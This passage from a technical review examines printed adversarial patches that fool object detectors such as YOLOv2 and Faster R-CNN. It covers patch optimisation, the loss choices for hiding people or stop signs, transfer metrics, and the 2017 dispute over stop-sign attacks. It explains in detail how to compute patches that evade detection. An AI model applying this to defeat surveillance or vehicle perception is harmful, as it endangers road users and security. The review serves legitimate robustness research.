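# Transfer of printed adversarial patches between object detectors and training sets

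## Object detectors, printed patches and surrogate models

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern, limited to one region of a scene, whose colours are computed to make a neural network mistake what is in the image. The attacker prints it on paper, card or cloth and places it in view of a camera, without touching the computer behind the camera. Brown, Mané and colleagues gave a well-known early demonstration in *Adversarial Patch* (2017). When they laid a printed sticker next to a banana on a table, an image-recognition network changed its label for the scene from "banana", with 97% confidence, to "toaster", with 99%. Later patches hide people or stop signs from software that locates objects in video, or make it report objects that are not there.

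An attacker computes the colours of such a patch using a particular network, often a downloaded one. The camera that films the printed patch may well run a network with a different design or different training images, and a patch that works well on the first network can have almost no effect on the second.

### Classifiers and detectors

A classifier takes in a whole image and outputs a probability for each class in its training data. Its answer is the class with the highest probability, so it gives one label and no location, even when the photograph contains several objects. Brown and colleagues believe their sticker works because only one label counts as correct in training, which rewards a network for picking out the most conspicuous item, and a computed pattern can be more conspicuous to the network than any real object. They expected the sticker to have less effect on a detector, which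 would report a toaster at the sticker's location without changing its output for the rest of the image.

A detector outputs a list of rectangles, each with a class and a confidence. Engineers usually build one from a classifier. To build YOLOv2, Redmon and Farhadi (2016), in *YOLO9000*, first trained a network to sort photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into 1,000 classes. They then replaced its last convolutional layer with new layers that output boxes. Ren, He and colleagues (2015), in *Faster R-CNN*, also started from networks trained on ImageNet. YOLOv2 and the older Faster R-CNN produce their boxes in different ways, and each is the surrogate or the victim in many patch experiments.

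### One image through YOLOv2

YOLOv2 is a one-stage detector, meaning that it scores locations and classes in a single pass. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes a version that divides the input image into a grid of 19 by 19 cells. The network shrinks each side of the image by a factor of 32, so an image 608 pixels wide produces 19 columns. The same weights also run on smaller inputs, and an image 416 pixels wide produces 13 columns.

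The network outputs five candidate boxes for every cell, or 1,805 for the photograph. Each has a starting shape that Redmon and Farhadi obtained by clustering the hand-drawn boxes in the training images, so even these shapes depend on the training set. Each box comes with 85 numbers. Four give its position and size, one is the box confidence, and 80 are class probabilities.

The box confidence is YOLOv2's objectness score. Its training target is the intersection over union of the candidate box and the true object's box, which is the area the two rectangles share divided by the total area they cover. The class probabilities are conditional: each is the probability of a class if the box does hold an object. Multiplying the box confidence by a class probability gives the box's score for that class. A box on the stop sign with a confidence of 0.8 and a stop-sign probability of 0.9 scores 0.72.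 Eykholt and colleagues discarded every box whose highest class score fell below a detection threshold of 0.1.

Several neighbouring boxes usually remain around the same sign. A final step, non-maximum suppression, keeps the box with the highest score and deletes the others that overlap it heavily, so the output lists the sign once.

Non-maximum suppression makes hiding an object harder. If a pattern suppresses only the best box on the sign, the detector keeps the next best one. Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) point out in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* that hundreds or thousands of candidate boxes usually overlap one object, and that a pattern must suppress all of them at once to erase it. Changing a classifier's single answer is much easier.

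### The same image through Faster R-CNN

Faster R-CNN is a two-stage detector. A stack of convolutional layers first turns the photograph, rescaled to about 1,000 by 600 pixels, into a feature map of roughly 60 by 40 positions. A small network, the region proposal network, then slides over this map and evaluates nine candidate boxes at each position, in three sizes and three proportions, for a total of about 20,000. It gives each box an objectness score and a correction to its edges. The score separates objects of any kind from background, so the stop sign has not yet been classified as a stop sign.

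Many of these proposals nearly coincide. Ren and colleagues delete a proposal when its intersection over union with a higher-scoring one exceeds 0.7, which leaves around 2,000. In their standard test, they pass up to 300 of the highest-scoring proposals to the second stage. That stage uses only the proposed regions of the same feature map and assigns each one a class, such as "stop sign". The design is old, but the survey *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) still lists autonomous driving and video surveillance among its uses.

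A patch can therefore hide the sign from Faster R-CNN either by keeping the sign's region out of the proposals or by disrupting the classification that follows. YOLOv2 predicts box confidence and class probability in the same pass, and it does so for fewer boxes, which have different shapes. A patch tuned to one detector may not have the same effect on the other.

### How the pattern is computed

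In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) froze all the weights of YOLOv2, which training would normally adjust, and optimised only the pixels of a patch, starting from random values. They ran YOLOv2 on photographs of people to locate each person, pasted the current patch onto them, and fed the altered photographs back in. From the resulting scores they calculated a loss, a number that is high while the detector still finds people. Backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how a network's output depends on its weights and inputs, then gave the direction in which to change each pixel to lower the loss. They repeated this over many batches of photographs to produce the finished patch.

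Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019), in *APRICOT*, write the objective in one line:

$$\hat{p} = \arg\min_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\; t \sim T}\left[\, L\big(f_\theta(t(x,p)),\, y'\big) \right]$$

Here *p* is the pixels of the patch and *x* is an image drawn from a collection *X*. The random transformation *t* sets the patch's position, size and rotation, and in many studies also its brightness and contrast, so *t(x, p)* is the image with the transformed patch in it. The detector *f* has fixed weights θ. The loss *L* measures how far the detector's output is from the outcome *y′* that the attacker wants. The symbol 𝔼 means the average over all these images and transformations, and the best patch minimizes this average.

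*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced the average over transformations, under the name Expectation Over Transformation. Patterns computed for one fixed image tend to stop working when the viewpoint or lighting changes. The method applies such changes at every step of the optimisation, so the resulting pattern has to withstand them. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a texture computed in this way, and a classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from varied viewpoints. Patterns for detectors must withstand still more variation, because objects can appear anywhere in the frame and at any size. In the first trials of Eykholt and colleagues, the pattern failed as soon as the stop sign moved from its original place in the image, so they then placed and rotated the sign at random during the optimisation.

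Studies use different ranges of rotation and size. Thys and colleagues rotated their patch by up to 20 degrees either way, enough for a person holding a board in front of the body. Braunegg and colleagues allowed every rotation and let the patch fill anything from 5 to 50 percent of the image. Many studies also add terms to the loss to make the patch more suitable for printing. Thys and colleagues, for example, penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

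Averaging over images makes a patch universal, meaning that one pattern works in many scenes, including scenes outside the collection *X*. The attacker need not know what else will be in the picture. The term goes back to *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), which described a faint overlay on the whole image that changes a classifier's label for most natural photographs. That paper called its overlays "doubly universal" because they also worked on other network architectures. For patches it is better to keep the two properties apart, as Wu and colleagues do when they list universality and transfer as separate goals, because a patch can work in many different scenes but on only one detector.

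### Hiding patches and creation patches

The formula does not specify the loss, which determines what the patch does. A hiding patch makes a detector miss a real object. For stop signs, Eykholt and colleagues used the highest stop-sign probability in any candidate box of any cell as the loss. Once that maximum drops below the detection threshold, no box can report a sign. Wu and colleagues instead summed a penalty over all candidate boxes with scores above a margin. Boxes below the margin add nothing to the loss, so they do not affect the optimisation.

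How well a patch hides people depends heavily on which detector score its loss minimises. Thys and colleagues compared three options on YOLOv2, the detector they had computed the patches against, by pasting the patches digitally into test photographs. The detector still found 78% of the people when the patch minimised only the class probability for "person", 39% when it minimised the product of class probability and objectness, and 26% when it minimised only objectness. It found 87% with a patch of random noise, so simply covering part of a person explains little of the effect. Attacking the class probability tends to push the box towards another class rather than remove it. One of the patches that minimised the product came to resemble a teddy bear, and Thys and colleagues noted that such a patch should transfer less well to a model whose training set has no teddy bears.

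A creation patch instead makes a detector report an object that is not there. Eykholt and colleagues computed one by first raising the confidence of a candidate box on the patch to 0.2, then raising the probability of "stop sign" in that box. Once this probability passes 50%, its product with the box confidence exceeds their threshold of 0.1, and the detector reports a stop sign. Braunegg and colleagues also made creation patches, for ten everyday classes such as apple, clock and person.

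A hiding patch must suppress every candidate box on the object, while a creation patch needs only one box to cross the threshold. But a hiding patch also covers part of the object, which helps somewhat, whereas a creation patch must provide all the evidence for a detection. The success rate for one type is therefore a poor guide to the success rate for the other.

### Surrogate and victim

Backpropagation needs all the weights θ in the formula, but an attacker who wants to get past a shop's camera will rarely have them. The attacker therefore usually computes the patch on a surrogate model, whose weights are available, and uses it against the victim model in the hope that it works there too. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) define transferability as the ability of an attack on one model to be effective against another, possibly unknown, model.

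Earlier results on classifiers gave researchers good reason to hope that attacks built on a surrogate model would transfer. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), the attackers could only send inputs to a remote classifier and read its labels. They used these labels to train a surrogate, then altered images until the surrogate misclassified them. The remote classifier misclassified 84% of the altered images. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports misclassification rates of 96% and 89% against classification systems run by Amazon and Google, after only 800 queries. But both papers attacked classifiers, which received the altered images as exact digital files. A printed patch has to remain effective after being printed and photographed, and it has to work against all of a detector's candidate boxes.

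Patch studies often use a public detector as the surrogate, without querying the target model. Braunegg and colleagues used three from a public model library. Wu and colleagues downloaded several and also retrained them from scratch to test whether a patch still works on the same architecture with new weights.

A patch's success rate on its own surrogate is its white-box rate, and its success rate on any other model is its transfer rate. The footage in which Thys and colleagues hold up a board and YOLOv2 fails to detect them shows a white-box result. It proves that the attack is possible, but only the transfer rate indicates how well a patch would work against a camera whose software the attacker has never examined. Early reports on transfer differed. Eykholt and colleagues found that stop-sign patterns computed on YOLOv2 also worked on Faster R-CNN, at least indoors, whereas Thys and colleagues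 wrote that their person-hiding patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN.

### The image sets

Surrogate and victim can also differ in the photographs that shaped their weights. Three collections recur in this work:

- **COCO**, which Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, assembled from 328,000 images of everyday scenes, with 2.5 million labelled objects of 91 types.
- **Pascal VOC**, an older benchmark with 20 classes. Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues describe its 2007 edition as consumer photographs from the website Flickr; it has about 10,000 images.
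- **INRIA Person**, more than 1,800 annotated images of people in varied poses and settings, which *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (2005) introduced.

An image set can serve as the detector's training data, which fixes θ, or as the collection *X* used to optimise the patch. Wu and colleagues used COCO for both. Thys and colleagues attacked a detector trained on COCO but optimised their patch on INRIA images, because these mostly show whole pedestrians, with the torso in a predictable place. They noted that the label "person" in COCO and VOC can apply to a single hand.

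## What a transfer rate measures

Researchers score patches in several ways, and the same patch can look dangerous under one measure and nearly harmless under another. A transfer rate means little unless the reader knows what the researchers counted, what settings they used, and how much of the effect came from just covering part of the object.

### Counting failures

For a hiding patch, the simplest measure is the share of video frames in which the detector misses the object. Eykholt and colleagues filmed a patched stop sign, starting 30 feet away and continuing until it left the picture, then ran the detector on every frame and counted the frames without a stop-sign box. With their printed poster over the sign, YOLOv2 missed it in 156 of 215 outdoor frames, or 72.5%. *REAP* (2022), a benchmark of patched traffic signs, reports a similar measure for still images, the false negative rate.

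Braunegg and colleagues photographed creation patches and measured the share of photographed patches with at least one fooling event, which is a detection that overlaps the patch. Ten false boxes on one patch therefore count once. A fooling event is "targeted" if the detector names the class they computed the patch for.

Wu and colleagues score the attack separately for each person who holds or wears a patch. The attack is a full success if the detector outputs no box for that person, a partial success if the box covers less than half of the person, and a failure otherwise. A reader comparing their rates with someone else's needs to know whether those rates include partial successes.

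*Breaking the Illusion* (2024) measures the effect of one of its patch types by the detector's confidence in the object. Confidence can reveal a weak effect that a yes-or-no count misses. But a fall in confidence from 0.9 to 0.6 makes no difference to a camera system that keeps every box above 0.5.

### Average precision under attack

All the yes-or-no counts depend on the detection threshold. AP avoids this by covering the whole range of thresholds. The evaluator sorts the detector's boxes by confidence and goes down the list, marking a box as correct if it overlaps a real object well enough. At each step, precision *P* is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall *R* is the share of real objects found so far. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall:

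$$\mathrm{AP} = \sum_i (R_i - R_{i-1})\,P_i$$

A detection usually counts as correct if its intersection over union with the ground-truth box is at least 0.5, but not always. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) averages AP for the class "person" over overlap requirements from 0.5 to 0.95. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) uses "mAP" only for an average over overlap requirements, but many other papers use it for an average over classes, so the mAP figures in two papers can be different quantities.

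A low AP under attack may also reflect a detector that was already poor, so some studies report the drop in AP. Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024), in *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, call their measure the "relative mAP drop", but they describe it as an absolute difference, mAP on clean images minus mAP on patched ones. Falls from 80 to 60 and from 40 to 20 therefore both count as 20 points, although the first detector lost a quarter of its mAP and the second lost half.

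For creation patches, a high AP can mean that the patch is working rather than failing. This is true of the mAP in *DisPatch* (2025), which tests a defence on the APRICOT photographs and treats the patch itself as the true object.

### One patch, several verdicts

AP depends only on the order of the boxes by confidence, so a successful attack can leave it unchanged. Suppose a patch lowers the confidence of every correct box from 0.9 to 0.2, while all false boxes stay below 0.2. The order and AP stay the same, but a camera with a threshold of 0.5 no longer detects anyone.

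Researchers more often worry that AP overstates an attack. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this happens. A patch may break one good box into several fragments, none of which overlaps the person enough to count as correct, or it may shrink the box to the person's upper half. In both cases AP falls sharply, but a car that brakes for any detected pedestrian would still brake. Wu and colleagues also found that printed shirts lowered AP more than they raised the success rate, because the detectors tended to output fragmented boxes.

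Cao and colleagues propose a stricter measure, under which a person counts as hidden only if no predicted box touches them. They pasted a patch computed on YOLOv2 onto photographs of people and ran YOLOv3 on the result. AP was 32.22, measured against YOLOv3's own output on the clean images, so unpatched images would score 100. YOLOv3 missed 52.28% of the people under the usual overlap rule, and the attack succeeded in 36.16% of images under the strict rule. The strict measure is still lenient in one respect, because an image with several pedestrians counts as a success if just one of them disappears.

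False boxes can distort AP still more. In *Benchmarking and deeper analysis of adversarial patch attack on object detectors* (2022), Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues placed patches in a corner of the image, away from the people, and measured YOLOv2's AP for "person". One attack reduced it from 76.13 to 10.56, but when they left out the false boxes on the patch, AP was 74.36. The detector still found almost everyone, but it also reported people on the patch with enough confidence to rank them above real ones. Such an attack would be useful for flooding a system with false alarms but not for hiding a pedestrian.

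### Threshold, overlap and patch size

A higher detection threshold makes a hiding patch look more successful and a creation patch less so. Comparing two detectors is therefore unfair if one has a much stricter threshold, as in the stop-sign test of Eykholt and colleagues, which used 0.1 for YOLOv2 and a default of 0.8 for Faster R-CNN. Using the same threshold for both would not fully solve the problem, since a confidence of 0.5 may not mean the same thing in two networks. Wu and colleagues tuned the threshold of each detector except YOLOv2 to give the best balance of precision and recall on ordinary COCO images. That seems better, because it compares detectors at settings someone might use.

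The overlap rule also has to suit the attack. Braunegg and colleagues accept an overlap of only 0.10 because their patches often produce clusters of small boxes, many of which would be excluded by a rule meant for whole pedestrians.

Any difference between the results of Bayer and colleagues and those of *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) could come from patch size and placement rather than from the detectors. Bayer and colleagues scale a square patch to 75% of the shorter side of the person's box, while the 2026 paper uses 50% in its main tests, so the larger patch covers 2.25 times the area. The 2026 paper also places a patch on each person with a probability of only one half, so its AP mixes patched and unpatched people.

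The size and shape of a printed patch in an image depend on the camera's distance and angle. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) photographed printed patches on seven objects, including a stop sign and a laptop, and grouped the results by distance and angle. The success rate against a classifier was 45.26% overall, but ranged from 0.19% to 66.89% between groups. Photographs taken mostly from one position could have produced almost any rate in that range, depending on the position.

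### The raw rate and the corrected ratio

The raw transfer rate is the transfer rate with no allowance for the effect of covering. It is the figure that matters to someone running a camera, who does not care whether the detector missed a person because of the pattern or because a large sheet of paper hid their torso. Measuring how much of the pattern's effect carries over requires subtracting the effect of covering and comparing the rest with what a patch computed on the victim detector itself can do.

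Let *C* be the victim's score with a control patch, *T* its score with the transferred patch and *W* its score with its own patch. The score can be AP or the number of people detected, as long as all three use the same images and settings. The control-corrected transfer ratio is

$$\text{corrected ratio} = \frac{C - T}{C - W}$$

A ratio of 0 means the transferred patch has no more effect than the control, and a ratio of 1 means it has as much effect as the patch made for the victim detector.

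An invented example shows how far the two quantities can differ. A detector examines 100 people four times:

| What the people carry | Detected | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95 | 5 |
| Grey poster | 80 | 20 |
| Transferred patch | 60 | 40 |
| Victim's own patch | 20 | 80 |

The detector misses 40 of 100 people when they carry the transferred pattern, so the raw transfer rate is 40%. It misses 20 with a plain grey poster, so the transferred pattern adds 20 misses. The victim's own pattern adds 60. The corrected ratio is therefore 20/60, or one third. Dividing the raw miss rates, 40% by 80%, would overstate it as one half.

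*MVPatch* (2023) also measures against a control. Its score for transferability across detectors uses their mAP with grey and random-noise images as a reference. The choice of control affects the result. If a noise poster in the example left 85 people detected instead of 80, the ratio would rise from 0.33 to 0.38. Grey can also affect detection. Bayer and colleagues found that all their detectors were sensitive to one mid-grey, and they suspect this is because training software often uses that shade to fill empty parts of an image.

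### Three changes that share one name

Papers use "transfer" for at least three kinds of change: from one model to another, from models trained on one dataset to models trained on another, and from a digital file to the physical world. Wu and colleagues list all three in their introduction.

**Another model.** The victim may have a different architecture or only new weights, and Labarbarie and colleagues treat the two as separate tests.

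**Another training set.** Here the victim was trained on different photographs from those used to compute the patch. *DPatch* (2018), an early study of patches for detectors, planned separate tests for a new detector and a new training set. The second test would use a patch computed on COCO against a victim trained on Pascal VOC. The paper used a loose criterion, counting the patch as transferred if mAP "obviously decreased".

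Many papers also use the term "transfer between datasets" when only the test photographs change. Wu and colleagues tested their COCO patches on INRIA photographs, using detectors trained on COCO and detectors trained on VOC. The tests with COCO detectors show that the patches work in new scenes, which is universality. Only the tests with VOC detectors show whether the patches still work when the victim was trained on different data.

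Printing can weaken a patch even when surrogate and victim are the same network. Yuan and Zhang tested patches on the classifier they had computed them against, comparing photographs of the printed patches with digital versions in which they pasted the flat pattern into reconstructions of the same scenes. Overall success rates were fairly close, at 51.72% for the pasted patches and 45.26% for the printed ones. At less than a metre and an angle above 45 degrees, however, pasted patches succeeded 59.85% of the time and printed ones 0.19%.

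When a printed patch fails on a new detector, the cause may be the printing, the change of model, or both. Separating the two effects requires testing the same prints on the surrogate, preferably using the same photographs. The loss from file to print is then the digital white-box rate minus the printed white-box rate, and the loss from changing the model is the printed white-box rate minus the printed transfer rate.

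### Cases that strain the definitions

**The victim misses the object anyway.** Suppose that a detector finds only 40 of 100 distant people when they carry nothing, 38 with a grey poster, 36 with a transferred patch and 35 with its own patch. The raw transfer rate is 64%, though the transferred patch hides only two more people than the grey poster does. The corrected ratio is two thirds, but that is only two people divided by three. When the victim's own patch hides barely more people than the control, the ratio is too unstable to use.

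For such cases, Yuan and Zhang report "attack gain", the failure rate with the patch minus the failure rate without it, which is only four points here. Cao and colleagues drop every image in which the detector finds no person before the attack. Both methods need results for the bare object. Eykholt and colleagues give none for a bare stop sign, so their tables do not show in how many frames the detectors would have missed the sign anyway.

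**A transferred patch can beat the victim's own.** On one version of Faster R-CNN, Wu and colleagues measured an AP of 50 with a grey patch, 23.5 with the patch computed on that detector, and 21.5 with the patch computed on YOLOv2. The corrected ratio is 28.5 / 26.5, or 1.08. The optimisation on Faster R-CNN did not find the best possible patch for that detector, and *W* is a benchmark set by that one attempt, so a ratio above 1 does not mean that more than the whole effect transferred.

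Whether a transfer ratio exceeds 1 can depend on the measure. Cao and colleagues tested YOLOv4 with a patch computed on YOLOv4 and one computed on SSD. Under their strict rule, the SSD patch succeeded in 35.72% of images and the YOLOv4 patch in 23.78%. But AP was slightly lower with the YOLOv4 patch (65.37 against 68.14), so the YOLOv4 patch was stronger by that measure.

A transfer rate can depend heavily on whether it counts all fooling events or only targeted ones. If an attacker computes a creation patch for "person" and the victim detector reports a kite where the patch is, that is a fooling event but not a targeted one. When Braunegg and colleagues digitally inserted patches computed on SSD and ran Faster R-CNN, they counted targeted events for 8% of the patches and fooling events of any kind for 71%.

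The detectors often reported square patches as kites and round ones as doughnuts, and Braunegg and colleagues suspect that the bright colours contribute to the kites. A brightly coloured card with no computed pattern might cause some of these detections too. Every APRICOT photograph shows a computed patch, so the collection has no control to test this. The targeted rate is better evidence that the computed pattern transferred, although a false kite can still be a problem for whoever runs the detector.

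### Why frames are not independent trials

For a result of 156 out of 215, the usual 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way, but that assumes the frames are independent. Each condition in the stop-sign experiments consists of several seconds of video, in which neighbouring frames show nearly the same sign at nearly the same size, angle and brightness. Failures also come in runs. Eykholt and colleagues noticed that YOLOv2 found the sign very often once their stickers began to leave the picture.

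If any two of *n* frames have a correlation ρ in their outcomes, they carry as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 215 frames and a correlation of only 0.1, that is fewer than 10, and the margin of error grows to about 28 points. Recording at a higher frame rate would hardly help, because it adds more copies of the same views. The result also depends on how long the camera spends at each distance.

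New recordings reduce the uncertainty in a transfer rate because results can vary between videos. In their creation tests, Eykholt and colleagues attached several copies of a sticker to a cupboard and an office wall, and YOLOv2 reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video.

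## From image classifiers to object detectors

In 2017, two research groups disagreed over whether a printed pattern computed on a classifier also works against a detector. One group had made stop signs that a road-sign classifier misclassified as speed-limit signs. The other ran the same footage through YOLO and Faster R-CNN, and both detectors still identified the signs as stop signs. Because both groups used the same prints and video, printing and camera angle cannot explain the difference between the classifier's and detectors' results.

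### Stop signs that fooled road-sign classifiers

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017), Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues attacked two small road-sign classifiers. The first, LISA-CNN, has three convolutional layers and a final layer that sorts signs into 17 American types. The group trained it on 4,083 images from LISA, a collection of US road signs, and it reached 91% accuracy. They trained the second on a German collection in which they had replaced the German stop signs with American ones. Both classifiers accept only 32-by-32-pixel images, so the group had to crop every photograph to the sign and resize the crop before testing it.

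To make the patterns robust, they averaged the loss over photographs of real signs taken from different distances and angles. A mask confined the changes to the sign. In one version, they printed a full-size stop sign on poster paper, with faint changes all over its face that made it look faded. In the others, they put printed stickers on a real sign, either black and white rectangles or the words "LOVE HATE". Only the stickers are patches in the strict sense, because the poster alters the whole sign.

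The group photographed each sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. LISA-CNN labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 photographs with the poster, all 15 with the rectangles and 10 with the lettering. The group then drove towards the sign with a phone mounted on the car and kept every tenth frame. LISA-CNN gave the false label in all 37 frames with the poster and 28 of 33 with the rectangles, and it recognised an unaltered sign in every frame of a comparison drive. Rectangles computed on the second classifier fooled that classifier in 12 of 15 photographs and 28 of 32 frames.

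These are all white-box rates, and Evtimov and colleagues left the transfer of physical patterns to later work. The white-box result has held up. *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers* (2021) recreated the sticker attack and obtained the intended false label in 95.56% of photographs and some false label in all of them. However, LISA-CNN may be unusually easy to fool, so success against it is weak evidence that an attack will fool other networks. In *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025), which tests LISA-CNN on Street View images of signs, a plain black or white sticker in the right place caused a wrong label with a confidence of up to 90%.

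### The same footage through two detectors

In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues tested the signs on YOLO, with COCO-trained weights, and on a pretrained Faster R-CNN (*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*). Both detectors found the stop sign in every altered example from the earlier paper's sample photographs. In the driving videos, both found the poster and sticker signs about as well as real ones. Both had trouble with small, distant signs, YOLO more than Faster R-CNN. YOLO did better when the group later obtained the videos at full resolution.

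Lu and colleagues report no detection rates. They show example frames, link to videos, and write that the effects are "so strong that there is no point in significance testing". That is reasonable for their main conclusion, because the rectangles had fooled LISA-CNN in 85% of sampled frames, and a failure on that scale would be obvious in the videos. A smaller effect would be much harder to see. If a detector found the real sign in 95% of frames and the stickered one in 85%, or detected the stickered sign a few metres later, a viewer could still judge the two about equal. The videos therefore rule out wholesale transfer but not a modest loss of detections.

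### A counted print test

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) had published a quantitative test three months earlier, in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. They photographed 180 stop signs from a car. For 100 of the photographs, they computed changes to the sign to fool YOLO. For another 30, they targeted their own road-sign classifier, trained on German signs and on crops of the remaining stop signs. They printed the cropped signs on A4 paper, photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, and ran YOLO on all the new photographs. The results for the 30 signs altered to fool the classifier therefore test transfer from classifier to detector.

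Three methods produced the printed signs. "Fast sign" changes all the pixels in a single step, the iterative method takes 20 smaller steps, and L-BFGS is an optimiser that looks for a small change that still fools the model. None of them averages over viewpoints. Because all three alter the whole sign, the prints are not patches.

The paper's main measure is the destruction rate, the share of successful digital attacks that stop working once someone prints and photographs the image, so a high rate means the attack has failed.

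| Changes computed on | Method | YOLO detects at 0.5 m | YOLO detects at 1.5 m | Destruction rate at 0.5 m | Destruction rate at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO | Clean print | 65% | 28% | – | – |
| YOLO | Fast sign | 57% | 29% | 78% | 82% |
| YOLO | Iterative | 29% | 27% | 32% | 86% |
| YOLO | L-BFGS | 34% | 33% | 51% | 93% |
| Classifier | Clean print | 67% | 30% | – | – |
| Classifier | Fast sign | 47% | 7% | 70% | 22% |
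| Classifier | Iterative | 40% | 20% | 60% | 67% |
| Classifier | L-BFGS | 67% | 34% | 90% | 100% |

The effect of changes computed on YOLO itself depended mostly on distance. The iterative prints cut detection by more than half at 0.5 metres and had almost no effect at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues concluded that a car approaching such a sign would read it correctly in most frames, and that a running majority vote over the frames would correct the errors in the rest.

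The paper's results for classifier-made patterns are less reassuring than its title, because these patterns sometimes do carry over to a detector. Fast-sign prints reduced YOLO's detections at 1.5 metres from 30% to 7%, and the iterative prints also reduced detections at both distances. Lu and colleagues suggest that the changes computed on the classifier were coarser, so a camera could still pick them up from further away.

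The destruction rates are based on very few signs, though. They match fractions of the clean prints that YOLO detected at the same distance, which was 9 signs for the classifier rows at 1.5 metres, so the 22% would be 2 of 9 and the 100% would be 9 of 9. The test also had no control print. The fast-sign and iterative methods could shift each colour value by up to 51 of 255 levels, which visibly degrades a sign, and random noise of the same strength might have hidden some of the signs too.

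### The argument from cropping and box shift

Lu and colleagues also tried to explain why the signs had failed. They interpreted the cropping step in the road-sign experiments as a substitute for the part of a detector that finds the sign, and gave several reasons for arguing that it was a poor substitute.

**Tight crops remove differences in scale and reduce differences in angle.** A nearby sign may be 300 pixels wide in the photograph and a distant one 60, but after cropping and resizing both are 32 pixels wide. The classifier receives nearly the same picture each time, apart from lost detail, so the pattern never has to work at different sizes. Stretching a slanted view back to a square also undoes much of the slant, but Evtimov and colleagues noticed that their stickers still came out narrower after resizing at steep angles, so they had to print wider ones. Their stickers also tended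 to fail within about five feet of the sign, which suggests that cropping had not removed every effect of viewpoint.

**Detectors place their boxes inexactly.** If the box is off-centre, the pattern appears in a different place relative to the box each time, and Lu and colleagues speculated that this would disrupt it. The usual scoring rule allows a lot of movement. For a square sign of width *w* and a box of the same size shifted sideways by *d*, the overlap is

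$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{w(w-d)}{w(w+d)} = \frac{w-d}{w+d}$$

This reaches 0.5 when *d* is one third of *w*, so a box can be off by a third of the sign's width and still count as correct. In a crop 32 pixels wide, that is almost 11 pixels, enough to push a sticker near the edge out of the crop.

The boxes do shift, but Lu and colleagues did not test whether the shift broke the pattern. They could have done so by moving the crops a few pixels before feeding them to LISA-CNN, or by letting a detector choose the crops. The explanation also fits Faster R-CNN better than YOLO, which never cuts out a region to classify.

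**Detectors can use the surroundings.** A road-sign classifier receives only the sign, while a detector can also use the pole and the roadside. The July experiment gives this some support: YOLO found 30% of the clean signs in the full photographs but only 11% after cropping. The drop could also come from the unusual size of a sign that fills the frame. Ding, Chen and colleagues claim almost the opposite in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection Using Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion*, that detectors rely more on local regions and classifiers more on the whole image. They give this as the reasoning behind an attack that adds noise to the entire image, and a classifier of whole scenes is a different case from one that receives only tight crops. Neither paper measures how well context protects a detector from a patch, and Lu and colleagues left its value open.

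**Each prediction uses more pixels.** Lu and colleagues compared the classifiers' 32 by 32 pixel inputs with a version of YOLO that divides a 448 by 448 pixel image into 7 by 7 cells, so that every prediction uses at least 64 by 64 pixels. They argued that an attacker needs to change fewer pixels when the input has fewer. This is their weakest reason. The YOLO paper they cite describes YOLOv2, whose cells cover 32 by 32 pixels, although its predictions use a wider area than the cell. In any detector, the number of pixels on the sign depends mainly on how close the camera is, and a sticker that covers a tenth of the sign covers a tenth of its pixels at any resolution.

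Cropping was one of several things that changed in the October test. The detectors also had deeper networks, different training images and a different set of classes. COCO has a class for stop signs but none for speed-limit signs, so a detector trained on it could not have output "Speed Limit 45" whatever the stickers looked like. The attack could only have succeeded by suppressing the "stop sign" detection or changing it to an unrelated class, and nobody had optimised the stickers for either. This mismatch would have weakened the attack even if YOLO had placed its boxes perfectly.

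### The toaster patch on Faster R-CNN

The "toaster" sticker of Brown and colleagues helps test the box-shift explanation. They computed it on ImageNet classifiers while placing it at random positions, sizes and angles, so small shifts should do it little harm. *DPatch* shows a photograph with this patch pasted in, and Faster R-CNN still recognises all the objects. If shifted boxes were the main obstacle, this patch should have worked better than most.

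The demonstration is weaker than it looks. It is a single picture with no success rate, and Brown and colleagues had expected a detector to go on finding the other objects. It would be more informative to know whether the detector would also report a toaster where the patch is. The detectors in the experiments of *DPatch* use the 20 classes of Pascal VOC, which do not include a toaster. If the detector in the picture used the same classes, it could not have reported one. A detector trained on COCO, which has a toaster class, would make a fairer test.

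*DPatch* attributes the failure to the large number of regions that Faster R-CNN proposes. But in the same paper, a small patch computed on Faster R-CNN and placed in the corner of each image reduced the detector's mAP from 75.10 to 0.98. A patch can evidently affect all those regions if it is optimised to do so, which Brown and colleagues' patch was not.

### Patterns computed on detectors

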